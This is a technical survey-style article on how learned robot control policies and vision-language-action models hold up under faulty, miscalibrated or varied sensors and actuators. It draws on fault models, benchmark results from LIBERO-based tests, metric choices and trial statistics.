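# Robustness of learned systems to faulty or varied sensors and actuators

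## Learned systems and the hardware they depend on

Robustness to faulty or varied hardware is the ability of a learned control system to keep doing its task when its sensors or actuators wear, break, slip out of calibration or come from another maker. A sensor, such as a camera, a microphone or an encoder that measures the angle of a robot's joint, turns some property of the world into numbers. An actuator, such as a motor or a hydraulic valve, turns numbers into a physical effect. The policy is the learned function between them that turns sensor readings, and sometimes memory of past readings, into actions.

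Engineers train a learned policy instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a function that has a very large number of adjustable weights and collect training data, either recordings of people steering the robot through the task or the robot's own attempts, usually in simulation. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights until the function's outputs score well. All of this data comes from particular hardware, real or simulated. If the camera was to the left of the table when people recorded the demonstrations, for example, the weights encode how to reach a cup as it looks from the left, and the robot will reach for the wrong place if someone moves the camera to the right. A hand-written controller usually stores the camera's position as a number in a file, so a technician can measure the position again and update the number, but a learned policy often has no such number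 to edit.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. New objects and new lighting cause it, and so do changes in hardware, even though the task stays the same. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the robot running a policy often differs from the one that collected the demonstrations. People bump cameras and remount them, gripper pads wear down, and the arm ends up on a different table. Their benchmark, *LIBERO-RIG*, alters a simulated robot arm without changing its tasks.

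### The problem in symbols

Let s be the state of the world at one moment, meaning the positions and speeds of the robot and everything around it. Let h be the hardware parameters, the properties of sensors and actuators that vary between units or change with damage, such as camera angle or motor strength. One step of control then runs as follows.

1. The sensors deliver an observation, o = g(s, h).
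2. The policy π computes a command, a = π(o). A policy with memory also uses earlier observations and commands.
3. The actuators turn the command into a physical effect, m(a, h), which moves the world to its next state, and the loop begins again.

The policy receives o and normally has no access to s or h. Some designs supply part of h. For example, *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (Arslan and Erkent, 2026) gives the policy a list of numbers describing each joint's working range and available torque. This helps only if the robot can measure those numbers.

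Robotics has a standard model for acting on incomplete readings, the partially observable Markov decision process, and the scheme above is that model with the hardware written out separately. A close predecessor is *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013), in which a set of unseen parameters governs how the world responds to actions. The parameters are set at the start of each task and stay fixed until the next one. This makes them much easier to infer than a hidden state that keeps changing, because every step of experience is evidence about the same quantity. In a later version, from *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of the parameters, and refines it by interacting with its surroundings. Broken hardware doesn't fit the 2013 model as well, because the parameters can change during a task, such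 as when a bearing seizes, and because they affect the sensor readings as well as how the robot moves.

A change in h affects the policy through g, because the same state produces a different observation, and through m, because the same command produces a different movement. That movement takes the robot to a state that may not appear in the training data, and the next observation comes from there. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect through m in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*. They studied vision-language-action models, which are large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then freed it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even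 though the arm was working normally again, because the arm had moved too far from any situation the policy could handle.

Cui and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of hardware change. An observable fault, such as a twisted camera mount, changes the camera image even though the arm and objects stay where they are. A latent fault leaves the image unchanged and shows only in how the robot moves or in the state it reports. One latent fault they study is a calibration error between camera and arm, which makes every command run in a frame rotated by 2 to 25 degrees. A policy that looks at one still image cannot detect this error, however good its vision is.

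Not every hardware change does harm. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of why policies trained in simulation perform poorly on real machines, distinguishes the difference between two environments from the difference in a policy's score across them. The same distinction applies to hardware. If J(π, h) is the average score of policy π on hardware h, then a change from h to h′ lowers the score by J(π, h) − J(π, h′). A small change can lower the score severely, and a large one can leave it unchanged.

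### How sensors fail

Car makers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, each of which can lead to the next. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes these terms from the safety standard ISO 26262. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked lens. It may produce an error, which is a gap between a measured value and the correct one. The error may lead to a failure, when the system stops doing what it should. Robustness work mostly tries to prevent errors from causing failures.

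Possenti and colleagues also count rain and fog as faults, though they note that these would not be faults under the strict standard. In the notation here, fog belongs to s because the sensor itself still works as well as before. The distinction matters in practice because fog is temporary, unlike a cracked lens.

The table lists the main sensor faults. x(t) is the reading a healthy sensor would give at time t, y(t) is the reading the policy receives, and τ is the time the fault begins.

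| Fault | What the policy receives | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b | a shock deforms part of a gyroscope |
| Gain error | y(t) = k·x(t) | the sensor's scale factor changes |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + d(t − τ), where d grows with time | slow warming or ageing |
| Noise | y(t) = x(t) + n(t), with n random and larger than in training | electrical interference |
| Delay | y(t) = x(t − Δ) | a slow data link |
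| Blackout | y(t) = 0, or an all-black image | a hand over the lens |
| Frozen reading | y(t) = x(τ) for all later t | image updates stop arriving |
| Changed mounting | y(t) is what a healthy sensor would report from a new position or angle | a bumped camera |

The fault formulas follow the usual ones, such as those in *Tureis* (2026), on smart-home sensors, and *NIGWO-iCaps NN*, on fibre-optic gyroscopes. The names for faults are less consistent. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which sets out fault terms for building ventilation, and *Tureis* both define drift as a deviation that grows with time, but the "Drift" scenario in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) adds a constant offset, which is usually called bias. Comparing two results on "drift" therefore requires checking which fault was tested in each.

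That benchmark gives a sense of how large sensor faults can be. It collects biases from the aerospace literature that range from 1.2% to 60% of a sensor's nominal value, and gain factors between 0.3 and 0.7. With a gain of 0.3, a robot moving at 1 metre per second measures its speed as 0.3 metres per second.

Bias is a worse fault than the table suggests, because feedback hides it. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) examines this problem in a device that splits water with an electric current. The controller adjusts the current until the measured value matches the target. If the target is 50 amperes and the sensor reads 2 amperes high, the controller settles at a true current of 48 amperes while the sensor reads 50. Because the reading matches the target, the bias can't be detected without a second source of information.

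Frozen readings can also pass for good ones. A stuck value may lie inside the normal operating range, as *Tureis* notes, and a blocked gyroscope may output zero, as a healthy one does when the robot is not turning. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of a frozen camera and a black one on two vision-language-action models. With a black image, the commanded direction of movement could change at once. With a frozen image from the wrist camera, the commands at first nearly matched those under healthy vision. The median cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.99 or higher over the first 20 steps, but fell to between −0.10 and 0.07 by steps 50 to 79. A frozen image is accurate when the fault starts and becomes more misleading as it ages, so a short test can miss the danger.

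Of the formulas in the table, the one for noise is the most idealized. Simulators commonly add random errors drawn from a bell curve of fixed width. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that real sensor noise depends on temperature, motion and surface, and that each error tends to resemble the one before it. A depth camera, for instance, loses whole patches of data along the edges of objects. A policy trained only with bell-curve noise may not be robust to the errors real sensors make.

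### How actuators fail

For actuators, a(t) is the command and u(t) is the effort the hardware delivers.

| Fault | What happens to the command |
|---|---|
| Power loss | u(t) = 0 |
| Locked joint | the joint angle stays at its value at time τ, whatever the command |
| Weakened motor | u(t) = k·a(t), with k between 0 and 1 |
| Backlash | after each reversal nothing moves until the motor has crossed a gap in the gears |
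| Delay | u(t) = a(t − Δ) |

One expression can describe several of these faults. Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation*, write the delivered signal as u = (1 − ε)·a + ε·r, where a is the controller's command, r is a value it did not command, and ε runs from 0 to 1. The actuator is healthy when ε = 0, and no signal gets through when ε = 1 and r = 0. When ε is between 0 and 1, the actuator is weakened if r is zero and disturbed if it is not. They use the same form of expression for speed sensors. They tested their controller on a 6,500-kilogram boom lift with a separate hydraulic motor for each wheel.

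The remaining case, ε = 1 with r not zero, is a stuck actuator, which differs from a locked joint. A valve stuck half open keeps driving its wheel, whereas a locked joint holds still and removes one degree of freedom from the arm. An unpowered joint may instead sag under its own weight.

Backlash and delay do not fit the expression, because the result depends on earlier commands as well as the present one. Every machine has some of both. Aljalbout and colleagues describe what lies between a policy's command and the motion: firmware that the manufacturer seldom opens to customers, hidden filters, current limits, and motor drivers that add hundreds of microseconds of delay. All of these are part of m, and so is the battery. Motor torque scales with supply voltage, so a robot's motors weaken as its battery voltage drops, most noticeably during hard acceleration.

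### Damage to one unit, variation between units

A bent camera bracket on one robot and a manufacturing tolerance across a thousand robots may produce the same value of h, but they are different problems for the people who have to make the system work.

Variation between units is present from the first day, so an engineer can measure the spread in a sample and calibrate each new unit before it starts work. It is reasonable here to assume that h stays fixed through a task. Variation between makes can also change the sizes of o and a and the forms of g and m, which no single number in h can express. For example, a new arm may have six joints where the old one had seven, or a new camera may have a different resolution.

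Damage occurs during use, at an unknown time, to an individual unit, and nobody has measured it beforehand. The range of possible damage is also hard to define, since a designer can write down the tolerance of a gear, but hardly every way in which a forklift might hit the robot. Experience from before the damage no longer describes the robot accurately, so a policy with memory has to discount it. Wear falls between manufacturing variation and damage because it is a form of damage, but slow enough that monthly calibration might keep up with it.

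### Three conditions for coping

A learned system can cope with a change in its hardware, whatever the cause, only if its sensors still provide the information the task needs, its remaining actuators can still do the task, and its policy can respond to the change.

An inequality makes the division precise. For given hardware h, let C(h) be the best score that any controller could reach if it had the true state and the true hardware parameters. Let B(h) be the best score for a controller that has only the sensor readings. Then

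J(π, h) ≤ B(h) ≤ C(h).

If C(h) is low, the actuators cannot do the task. If C(h) is high but B(h) is low, the necessary information is missing. If both are high but J(π, h) is low, the problem is the policy. Training changes only π, so it can raise J(π, h) towards B(h) but not above it. If the problem is in B(h) or C(h), the system needs a spare part or help from a human.

A redundant sensor can supply information that a failed one no longer provides. On a real WidowX arm putting a block into a bowl, Suh and colleagues blacked out the camera that views the whole scene. A policy with proprioception, the robot's readings of its own state such as joint angles and hand position, still succeeded in nine of ten trials, while a version without it failed all ten. With the wrist camera black, both versions failed every time. Joint angles can replace a picture of the arm, but they don't show where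 the block is. Ten trials per condition is a small sample, though a difference of nine successes to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

Jo and colleagues tested the model π0.5 as the policy for a simulated arm with seven joints. When they locked the second joint from the base, which mostly takes away vertical motion, the success rate was 0%. It was still above 85% when they locked the fifth or sixth joint. The complete failure seems to be due to the arm's physical limits, since many of the tasks become impossible with the second joint locked. Friction tests the policy more cleanly, because a stiff joint can still reach every position it could reach before. When they raised the friction of one joint at a time by a factor of 150, success fell from 96.6% to an average of 61.4%, even though the tasks remained feasible.

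Knowing which part has failed is not always enough to compensate for it either. In the locked-joint tests, Jo and colleagues told a conventional correction method exactly which joint was locked. At each step, the method moved the other joints to bring the hand as close as possible to the policy's target position. Average success fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.8%. Small remaining errors accumulated, and the arm drifted into postures that the policy did not handle.

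A success rate alone does not show whether a system failed because the task had become impossible or because the policy fell short. Cui and colleagues therefore checked that each altered setup in their benchmark could still be solved, either by one of the models under test or by a controller with access to the fault parameters, and that the camera changes had not pushed the goal out of view. In Heydari Shahna and colleagues' design for the boom lift, the machine can run for a short time with a dead or stuck speed sensor before it must stop for repair, but it must stop at once if a valve is dead or stuck. Degradation detection is the part of a system that decides when its own sensing or actuation is no longer good enough. If only the policy falls short, more training may help, for example domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many simulated versions of the world and the hardware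 with randomly drawn parameters.

### A robot that whistles

A simplified illustration puts numbers on all three conditions. Imagine a robot with rubber lips, a movable tongue and a microphone, whose task is to whistle a given note. Treat its mouth as a bottle. A physics page from UNSW, the University of New South Wales, derives the pitch of a bottle by treating the air in the neck as a small mass and the air in the body as a spring. If the plug of air moves inwards it squeezes the air behind it, the pressure rises, and the plug bounces back. For a neck of area A and effective length L on a cavity of volume V, the frequency is

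f = (c/2π)·sqrt(A/(V·L)),

where c is the speed of sound. Take a lip opening A of 0.2 cm², an effective length L of 1 cm, a mouth cavity V of 2.8 cm³ and c = 350 m/s, which suits warm air. The pitch comes out at about 1,490 Hz.

If damage to the lips makes the area of the opening, A, 20% too large, the note's frequency rises by 9.5%, because it is proportional to the square root of A and the square root of 1.2 is 1.095. That is 1.6 semitones (a semitone is the step between neighbouring keys on a piano), which any listener would hear. Because the frequency depends only on the ratio A/(V·L), moving the tongue to make the cavity's volume, V, 20% larger restores the original note.

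The microphone supplies the information, but the fault cannot be identified from its signal, because a cavity 17% smaller than commanded would sharpen the note by the same amount. This task does not require telling the two faults apart, because commanding a cavity 20% larger corrects either one. A policy needs only enough information about h to choose its action, which can be much less than it would need to determine h.

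If the policy learned one fixed tongue position per note, it will keep whistling 1.6 semitones sharp. The microphone works and the tongue could correct the pitch, but the policy doesn't use the microphone signal to adjust the tongue. A policy that learned to enlarge the cavity whenever the note is sharp would recover.

Lastly, suppose the tongue can enlarge the cavity by at most 30%. The robot can then learn to compensate for lips that open up to 30% too wide. If they open 50% too wide, the closest it can get is still about 1.2 semitones sharp. Training cannot correct this, because no tongue position within reach gives the right pitch.

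In a real mouth, the plug's effective length L is longer than the lips themselves, because some air on either side of the opening moves with the plug. UNSW estimates the extra length at very roughly 0.6 of the opening's radius outside and one radius inside. A wider opening therefore also has a longer plug. If L grows this way, a 20% larger opening raises the pitch by about 7.5% instead of 9.5%, and a 16% larger cavity would cancel the rise.

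The bottle is a doubtful model of whistling at this pitch. Kaburagi, Shimizu and Uezu (2018), in *A morphological and acoustic analysis of the vocal tract*, scanned one man, an amateur trombonist, while he whistled four notes from 698 to 1,865 Hz. His lip opening shrank from 0.40 cm² at the lowest note to 0.12 cm² at the highest, so 0.2 cm² is realistic. For the two low notes, his tongue and lips closed off a front cavity, roughly as the bottle model requires. For the two high notes, 1,396 and 1,865 Hz, he had only a narrow channel behind the lips and no separate cavity. The robot's 1,490 Hz falls between those two notes. A calculation using the whole shape of the vocal tract came within 8% of all four pitches. These results come from one whistler, but the formula should not be used to design a whistling machine.

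The formula also gives a pitch for openings that produce no tone in a real whistle. Tamilselvam and Ruiz, in *How do humans whistle?*, blew air through ring-shaped artificial lips and got a stable tone only for certain combinations of airflow and lip shape. Too narrow or too wide an opening suppressed the sound. For the robot, losing the tone is worse than producing a wrong note, because the microphone then detects no pitch and a policy that learned to correct sharp notes has no error to work from.

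## Measuring what each hardware change costs

The effect of a hardware change is the drop in score, J(π, h) − J(π, h′). Testers estimate it by running the same policy on the same tasks with the original hardware and with one thing changed, then comparing the success rates. Most published measurements for vision-language-action models use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that all use the same model of robot arm, the Franka Panda. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best open models succeed in 93 to 98% of its standard episodes, so the standard test no longer separates them well, and several groups have built harder versions.

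### Building a test

The tester first lists the parameters that differ between units or change in service: camera mounts, lenses, calibration, motor strength, control rate and gripper parts. Tests can miss a policy's dependence on any parameter left off this list. Cui and colleagues found that none of five earlier simulated benchmarks altered the wrist camera, the camera-to-arm calibration, the strength of the commands or the control rate, so a policy could do well on all five and still depend on one particular setup.

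A record of real changes is the best guide to how large each tested change should be. If a workshop recalibrates its cameras every month, the log of corrections shows how far the mounts move, and the test can use the median, 95th percentile and largest value as its severity levels. Data sheets give working ranges for parts that nobody has measured. Measuring ten units of a product gives a first estimate of how much units vary.

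Published benchmarks seldom choose severities this way. Cui and colleagues start with small changes and increase them, but they do not claim that any level matches measured drift. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades each altered task by how many of four reference models could solve it. The grade describes difficulty for those models, so a technician can't compare it with a calibration log. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) stayed closer to real parts in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, building simulated grippers from manufacturers' files and data sheets. One gripper's closing force can be set from about 20 to 140 newtons. Lowering it from the maximum to the minimum reduced the successes of one model, GR00T N1.7, from 29 in 100 to 14.

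Everything except the hardware has to stay fixed, including the instruction, the objects, their starting positions and the rule for success. Cui and colleagues also saved every fault value to a file beforehand, so that each model was tested with the same fault in the same episode.

A failure counts against the policy only if the task was still possible. This is simple to check when the fault has an exact inverse. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations on an arm whose commands ran in a rotated frame, rotating each command back by the same angle first. The replays succeeded about as often as on a healthy arm, so the tasks remained solvable even at 25 degrees. For changes without a simple inverse, such as a shifted base, they wrote a controller that followed the demonstrated path while re-reading the arm's true position. The check failed for 30 groups of episodes, but in 29 of those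 at least one model under test reached 30% or more of its normal success rate. The controller had been too weak, so its failures were little evidence that the tasks were impossible. Cui and colleagues kept every episode, because discarding those groups would have removed hard but fair cases and raised the scores, most of all for the less robust models.

The baseline test, with unaltered hardware, needs checking too. Hwang and colleagues ran an older model, OpenVLA, on one LIBERO suite and got 68%, 78% or 88% depending on how they seeded the simulator's random numbers and which version of the simulator they used. The OpenVLA and LIBERO papers specify neither setting. An error of 20 points in the baseline would hide the effects of most mild hardware faults.

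LIBERO understates the effect of moving the robot's base because it gives hand positions and commands in the coordinates of the room, as Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*. A real robot measures from its own base, so after a 10 cm shift its reported positions and commands are 10 cm off relative to the table. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the test with base coordinates, shifts of 5 to 10 cm with up to 15 degrees of rotation lowered the success rate of the model π0.5 by 22 percentage points, compared with 10.5 in the original test.

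### Eleven hardware changes in LIBERO-RIG

LIBERO-RIG is the most complete measurement so far. It covers 11 kinds of hardware change, which Cui and colleagues call axes, at five levels each. They tested nine models with 500 simulated episodes per condition, 881,500 in all. The table gives the success rate at the middle level, averaged over the eight models that ran on all four suites. Without any fault, the average success rate is 0.932.

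| Hardware change | Visible in a still image | Level 3 | Level 5 | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | yes | 20° of arc, distance × or ÷ 1.2 | 50°, × or ÷ 1.6 | 0.448 |
| Scene camera twisted on its mount | yes | 10° | 25° | 0.596 |
| Robot base shifted and turned | yes | 5 cm, 10° | 15 cm, 25° | 0.692 |
| Commands rotated about the vertical | no | 10° | 25° | 0.752 |
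| Lens with a different field of view | yes | ±8° | ±18° | 0.777 |
| Control rate other than 20 Hz | no | 50 Hz | 100 Hz | 0.786 |
| Table raised or lowered (two suites) | yes | ±4 cm | ±10 cm | 0.846 |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | only close up | ±15% | ±25% | 0.846 |
| Wrist camera twisted and slid | yes | 4°, 10 mm | 15°, 30 mm | 0.890 |
| Commands too strong or too weak | no | ±20% | ±50% | 0.908 |
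| Noise in the reported hand pose | no | 10 mm, 2° | 50 mm, 8° | 0.931 |

Across all the changes, the success rate falls to 0.914 at level 1, 0.845 at level 2, 0.767 at level 3, 0.591 at level 4 and 0.509 at level 5. It stays within 5% of the fault-free rate only at level 1.

The order of the rows depends on the severities that Cui and colleagues chose. At level 4, lowering the control rate to 5 Hz is the worst change, with a success rate of 0.153. At level 5, rotating the commands is the worst, with a success rate of 0.279, just below the rates for the two camera changes. There is no common scale for comparing 20 degrees of camera movement with 10 mm of noise, so someone with a real robot should look up each fault at the size they expect.

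The table's gripper row covers worn or oversized pads, but factories also replace whole grippers, a much larger change. When Hwang and colleagues did this in simulation with three industrial grippers, none of their five models succeeded in more than 30 of 120 attempts, compared with 96 to 116 with the original. A scripted grasp could still lift the bowl with each gripper. They then changed the gripper's appearance and mechanics separately. With only the new appearance, X-VLA succeeded in none of 100 episodes and GR00T N1.7 in 72. With only the new mechanics, X-VLA succeeded in 43 and GR00T in 29. The gripper change therefore reduced X-VLA's success mostly through appearance (g) and GR00T's mostly through mechanics (m).

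### Why moving the scene camera costs so much

A policy trained with a fixed scene camera reaches for the wrong place once someone moves or turns the camera. Li and colleagues calculate that turning the camera by 5 degrees shifts the target by 21 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. Besides shifting the image, moving the camera to a new position changes the apparent shapes of objects and which of them hide others. That is probably why it reduces performance more than turning the camera does.

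Some failures may also have occurred because the moved camera no longer had the objects in view. Cui and colleagues found a goal object out of view in 5% of the episodes with camera changes. But OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, fell to 0.23 on one suite at level 4 even though every goal object was visible. This drop probably came from the policy, with B(h) in the earlier inequality still high.

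A wrist camera helps when the scene camera is moved, because its own view doesn't change. Fei and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained on the scene camera alone. Both scored above 95% on standard LIBERO, but with altered scene-camera views the original scored 59.7% and the scene-only version 16.8%. A wrist camera doesn't guarantee robustness, though, and which camera needs the more secure mounting depends on the model. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, rotating the scene camera by 10 degrees cut X-VLA, which has a wrist camera, from 116 successes in 120 to 10, while rotating the wrist camera by the same amount left it with 113. π0.5 was more sensitive to the wrist camera than X-VLA, falling from 108 successes to 63 after a 10-degree rotation.

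### Noise in the report and noise in the controller

The favorable result for proprioception in the last row of the table covers only half of the fault. In a robot arm, the policy receives the measured pose as an input, and the low-level controller uses it to work out how to move the joints. Cui and colleagues added noise only to the policy's copy, so the arm still moved accurately. The policies could also locate the hand in the images, and two of the models, NORA and MolmoAct, do not take the pose as an input at all.

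They then tested OpenVLA-OFT on one suite with the same noise also added to the controller's own estimate. Noise of up to 5 mm made no visible difference. The success rate was 0.890 at 10 mm and 0.470 at 20 mm, compared with 0.960 when only the policy's copy had 20 mm of noise. A faulty joint encoder normally corrupts both copies, so the result in the table is too optimistic for a real encoder fault.

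### Faults in the motion

Training on altered images does not help with latent faults. Fei and colleagues made more than 20,000 demonstrations with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. The success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8% on their own benchmark. Cui and colleagues tested both the original model and the fine-tuned one, which they call OFT-Plus.

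| Hardware change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 0.590 | 0.787 |
| Scene camera twisted | 0.701 | 0.867 |
| Wrist camera mount | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| Commands rotated | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Commands too strong or weak | 0.910 | 0.911 |

The extra demonstrations, made by replaying recorded commands in front of altered scenes, teach the policy that different pictures can require the same command. When the command frame is rotated, the policy must instead learn to give a different command for the same first picture. Even the wrist camera, which the extra training did not change, showed no benefit.

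The form of the command makes a large difference when commands are rotated. Most of these models output relative commands, such as "move 2 cm forward", but X-VLA outputs absolute positions for the hand to reach. Averaged over all five levels of rotation, X-VLA's score fell from 0.976 without a fault to 0.968, while the score of π0.5, the best model overall, fell from 0.969 to 0.751.

Suppose the hand has to travel a distance D and every movement comes out rotated by an angle θ. A policy that sends relative commands without looking again ends up 2·sin(θ/2)·D from the target. For 20 cm and 15 degrees that is 5.2 cm, enough to miss a cup. With an absolute target, the controller measures the remaining gap at each step and moves some fraction k of it, in the rotated direction. Each step multiplies the gap by

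sqrt(1 − 2k·cos θ + k²).

With k = 0.5 and θ = 15°, the factor is 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.50 of a healthy arm. After ten steps the hand is within half a millimetre of the target.

A policy with relative commands can get some of this benefit by using new images more often. Hwang and colleagues rotated the frame by 15 degrees and found that π0.5 succeeded in 25 of 120 trials when it carried out 50 commands between images, and in 83 when it carried out 10. X-VLA succeeded in 114.

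X-VLA is only one model with absolute commands, and its training data also differs from that of the other models. The form of the fault also helped it, because Cui and colleagues rotated the movement towards X-VLA's target but left the target correct. On a real robot, a calibration error could put the target in the wrong place. If every target were rotated by 15 degrees about the robot's base, one 60 cm away would be off by about 16 cm, and the arm would settle at that wrong position. X-VLA also depends more on accurate proprioception. It was the only model whose performance dropped much under the harshest noise in the reported pose, falling to 0.777.

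Changing the control rate causes a different error, because it changes how much of each commanded movement the arm completes before the next command arrives. At 20 Hz the arm completes only about 17%, so the policies learn to command larger movements than they need. At 5 Hz it completes about 64% and overshoots. Cui and colleagues measured this on one replayed sequence, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not averages. OpenVLA-OFT kept 10% of its normal success rate at 5 Hz, mostly because it moved for too long on an old image. Allowing it four times as much simulated time raised this to 21%, but giving it a new image every 0.4 seconds, as often as at 20 Hz, raised it to 80%.

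The final benchmark omits the most destructive fault tried, a 400-millisecond delay to each command, which cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1% in a pilot test. Delay was left out because software around the policy can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before taking the next image. That works in LIBERO, where objects stay put until the robot touches them, but it wouldn't work beside a conveyor belt. Tests for settings with moving objects should therefore include delay.

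### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR

LIBERO-Plus, the earlier of the two, showed in 2025 that models with near-perfect LIBERO scores could still have severe weaknesses. Fei and colleagues varied seven factors. The closest to hardware changes are the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting posture and image noise. The model π0's score fell from 94.2% on standard LIBERO to 15.8% with changed viewpoints and 6.6% with changed starting postures.

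*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the later benchmark, applies 22 disturbances at three strengths to seven models. The disturbances affect images, instructions, proprioception, commands and the scene. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% on undisturbed tasks, and their average success rates under disturbance ranged from 40% to 63%. The disturbances also changed the models' ranking. AVA-VLA had a higher success rate than CogACT on undisturbed tasks (95% versus 94%), but a lower one with disturbances (49.7% versus 58.3%).

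The two 2026 benchmarks disagree about how much noise in the reported hand pose affects OpenVLA-OFT. Chen and colleagues found that its success rate fell from 92.5% without noise to 52% at 1 cm, 24% at 3 cm and 11.5% at 5 cm. Cui and colleagues tested the same released model with 5 cm of noise and measured 94.7%. LIBERO-MOR used more rotational noise, 15 degrees against 8 at the top level, but that hardly explains the gap, since Cui and colleagues replaced the reported pose with random values on one suite and the success rate did not fall.

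In the LIBERO-MOR results, almost every disturbance lowers the score by more than 20 points even at the mildest level, and often by about 30. Saving images as JPEG files at quality 90, a change people can barely notice, took π0.5 from 97% to 74.5%. Hiding the arm's state a tenth, half or all of the time left the same model at 69.5%, 72.5% and 70.5%. If the missing readings caused the loss, hiding all of them should lower the score more than hiding a few, so the disturbed runs probably share some other difference from the undisturbed ones. Pose noise also lowers π0.5's score more than removing the pose does, which would make sense if the noise reached the arm's controller, as in Cui and colleagues' second experiment.

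Both explanations are inferences from the published numbers. Running the test code with every disturbance set to zero would check the first. In LIBERO-RIG's partial check of this kind, NORA and MolmoAct, which don't receive the pose, scored exactly the same with pose noise as without it. Until someone resolves the conflict, LIBERO-MOR is more useful for comparing models under the same disturbance than for measuring how much a disturbance lowers performance.

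### Which number to report

A raw success rate reflects both skill and robustness, so a model that is mediocre on healthy hardware will also score poorly on damaged hardware, even if the damage barely lowers its score. The share of clean performance retained, J(π, h′)/J(π, h), removes this effect, but it can make a weak model look robust. A model that falls from 10% to 9% retains 90% of its performance but is still useless. The next table gives both measures for LIBERO-RIG, averaged over all levels, and each model's worst hardware change.

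| Model | Clean | Mean with faults | Share retained | Worst hardware change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.969 | 0.846 | 87% | 0.674 (wrist camera) |
| Cosmos Policy | 0.973 | 0.808 | 83% | 0.419 (control rate) |
| OFT-Plus | 0.970 | 0.796 | 82% | 0.608 (base shift) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.966 | 0.761 | 79% | 0.589 (base shift) |
| π0 | 0.919 | 0.752 | 82% | 0.575 (camera moved) |
| X-VLA | 0.976 | 0.710 | 73% | 0.295 (camera moved) |
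| MolmoAct | 0.845 | 0.595 | 70% | 0.215 (camera moved) |
| NORA | 0.838 | 0.550 | 66% | 0.116 (camera moved) |

π0 has a lower mean than OpenVLA-OFT but retains more of its clean performance. Cosmos Policy is second by its mean and only fifth by its worst case. X-VLA has the best clean score and one of the lowest means, yet it would be a sensible choice for a robot with a rigidly fixed camera and an unreliable calibration.

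An average also weights every fault equally, but faults do not matter equally in a real installation. If nobody will ever change the control rate, that column should not count against Cosmos Policy. For maintenance, a tolerance is more useful than any average. Cui and colleagues list the largest change each model withstands while still succeeding at least 80% of the time. For a twisted scene camera, this is 15 degrees for π0.5, 5 for OpenVLA-OFT and 2 for X-VLA. A technician can compare these figures directly with a calibration log.

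### How many trials are enough

Tests on real robots often use ten trials per condition, and nine successes out of ten looks like strong evidence. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With 9 successes in 10 trials (p = 0.9, n = 10), this gives 0.789 ± 0.193, or about 60% to 98%. The robot might fail as rarely as once in 50 attempts or as often as twice in five. The range narrows to 83% to 94% with 90 successes in 100 trials, and to 87% to 92% with 450 in 500.

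The formula assumes independent trials, but repeats of one task are not independent. If a policy can't grasp a particular mug, it will fail most of the 50 episodes with that mug. Cui and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of their middle-level result, 0.767, in two ways. The range is 0.765 to 0.769 if all 168,000 episodes are treated as independent, and 0.742 to 0.789, about 12 times as wide, if the task is treated as the independent unit. Extra repeats of the same ten tasks hardly narrow the second range, so extra testing time is better used on new tasks.

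### Faults in combination

Old robots rarely have just one fault, but tests of combined faults quickly become too large. Eleven axes form 11 × 10/2 = 55 pairs. With five levels per axis, each pair has 25 combinations, so testing every pair takes 1,375 conditions. At 500 episodes per condition, one model on one suite needs 687,500 episodes, 25 times as many as for single faults. All of LIBERO-RIG, with nine models and up to four suites each, used only slightly more episodes. The size of these tests is the main reason combined faults go largely untested.

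The few available results suggest that combined faults reduce success at least as much as would be expected from their separate effects. If two faults act independently, the success rate with both should be s₁·s₂/s₀, where s₀ is the rate without faults and s₁ and s₂ are the rates with each fault alone. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of six disturbances on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per combination, and consistently found success rates below this value. The six disturbances included lighting and object layout, so only some of the pairs concern hardware.

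Li and colleagues tested two hardware changes, a moved camera and a moved base, separately and together. With neither change, π0.5 had a success rate of 96.0%. The rate fell to 82.5% with the largest camera shifts, 74.0% with the largest base shifts, and 60.5% with both. The combined result is close to the 63.6% expected if the two effects were independent, and with 200 episodes per condition, the difference could be chance. When they trained the same kind of model with only 50 demonstrations per task, the success rate fell by 17 points for the camera, 21.5 for the base and 40 for both. A robot might therefore pass an 80% threshold with either change alone but fall far below it with both.

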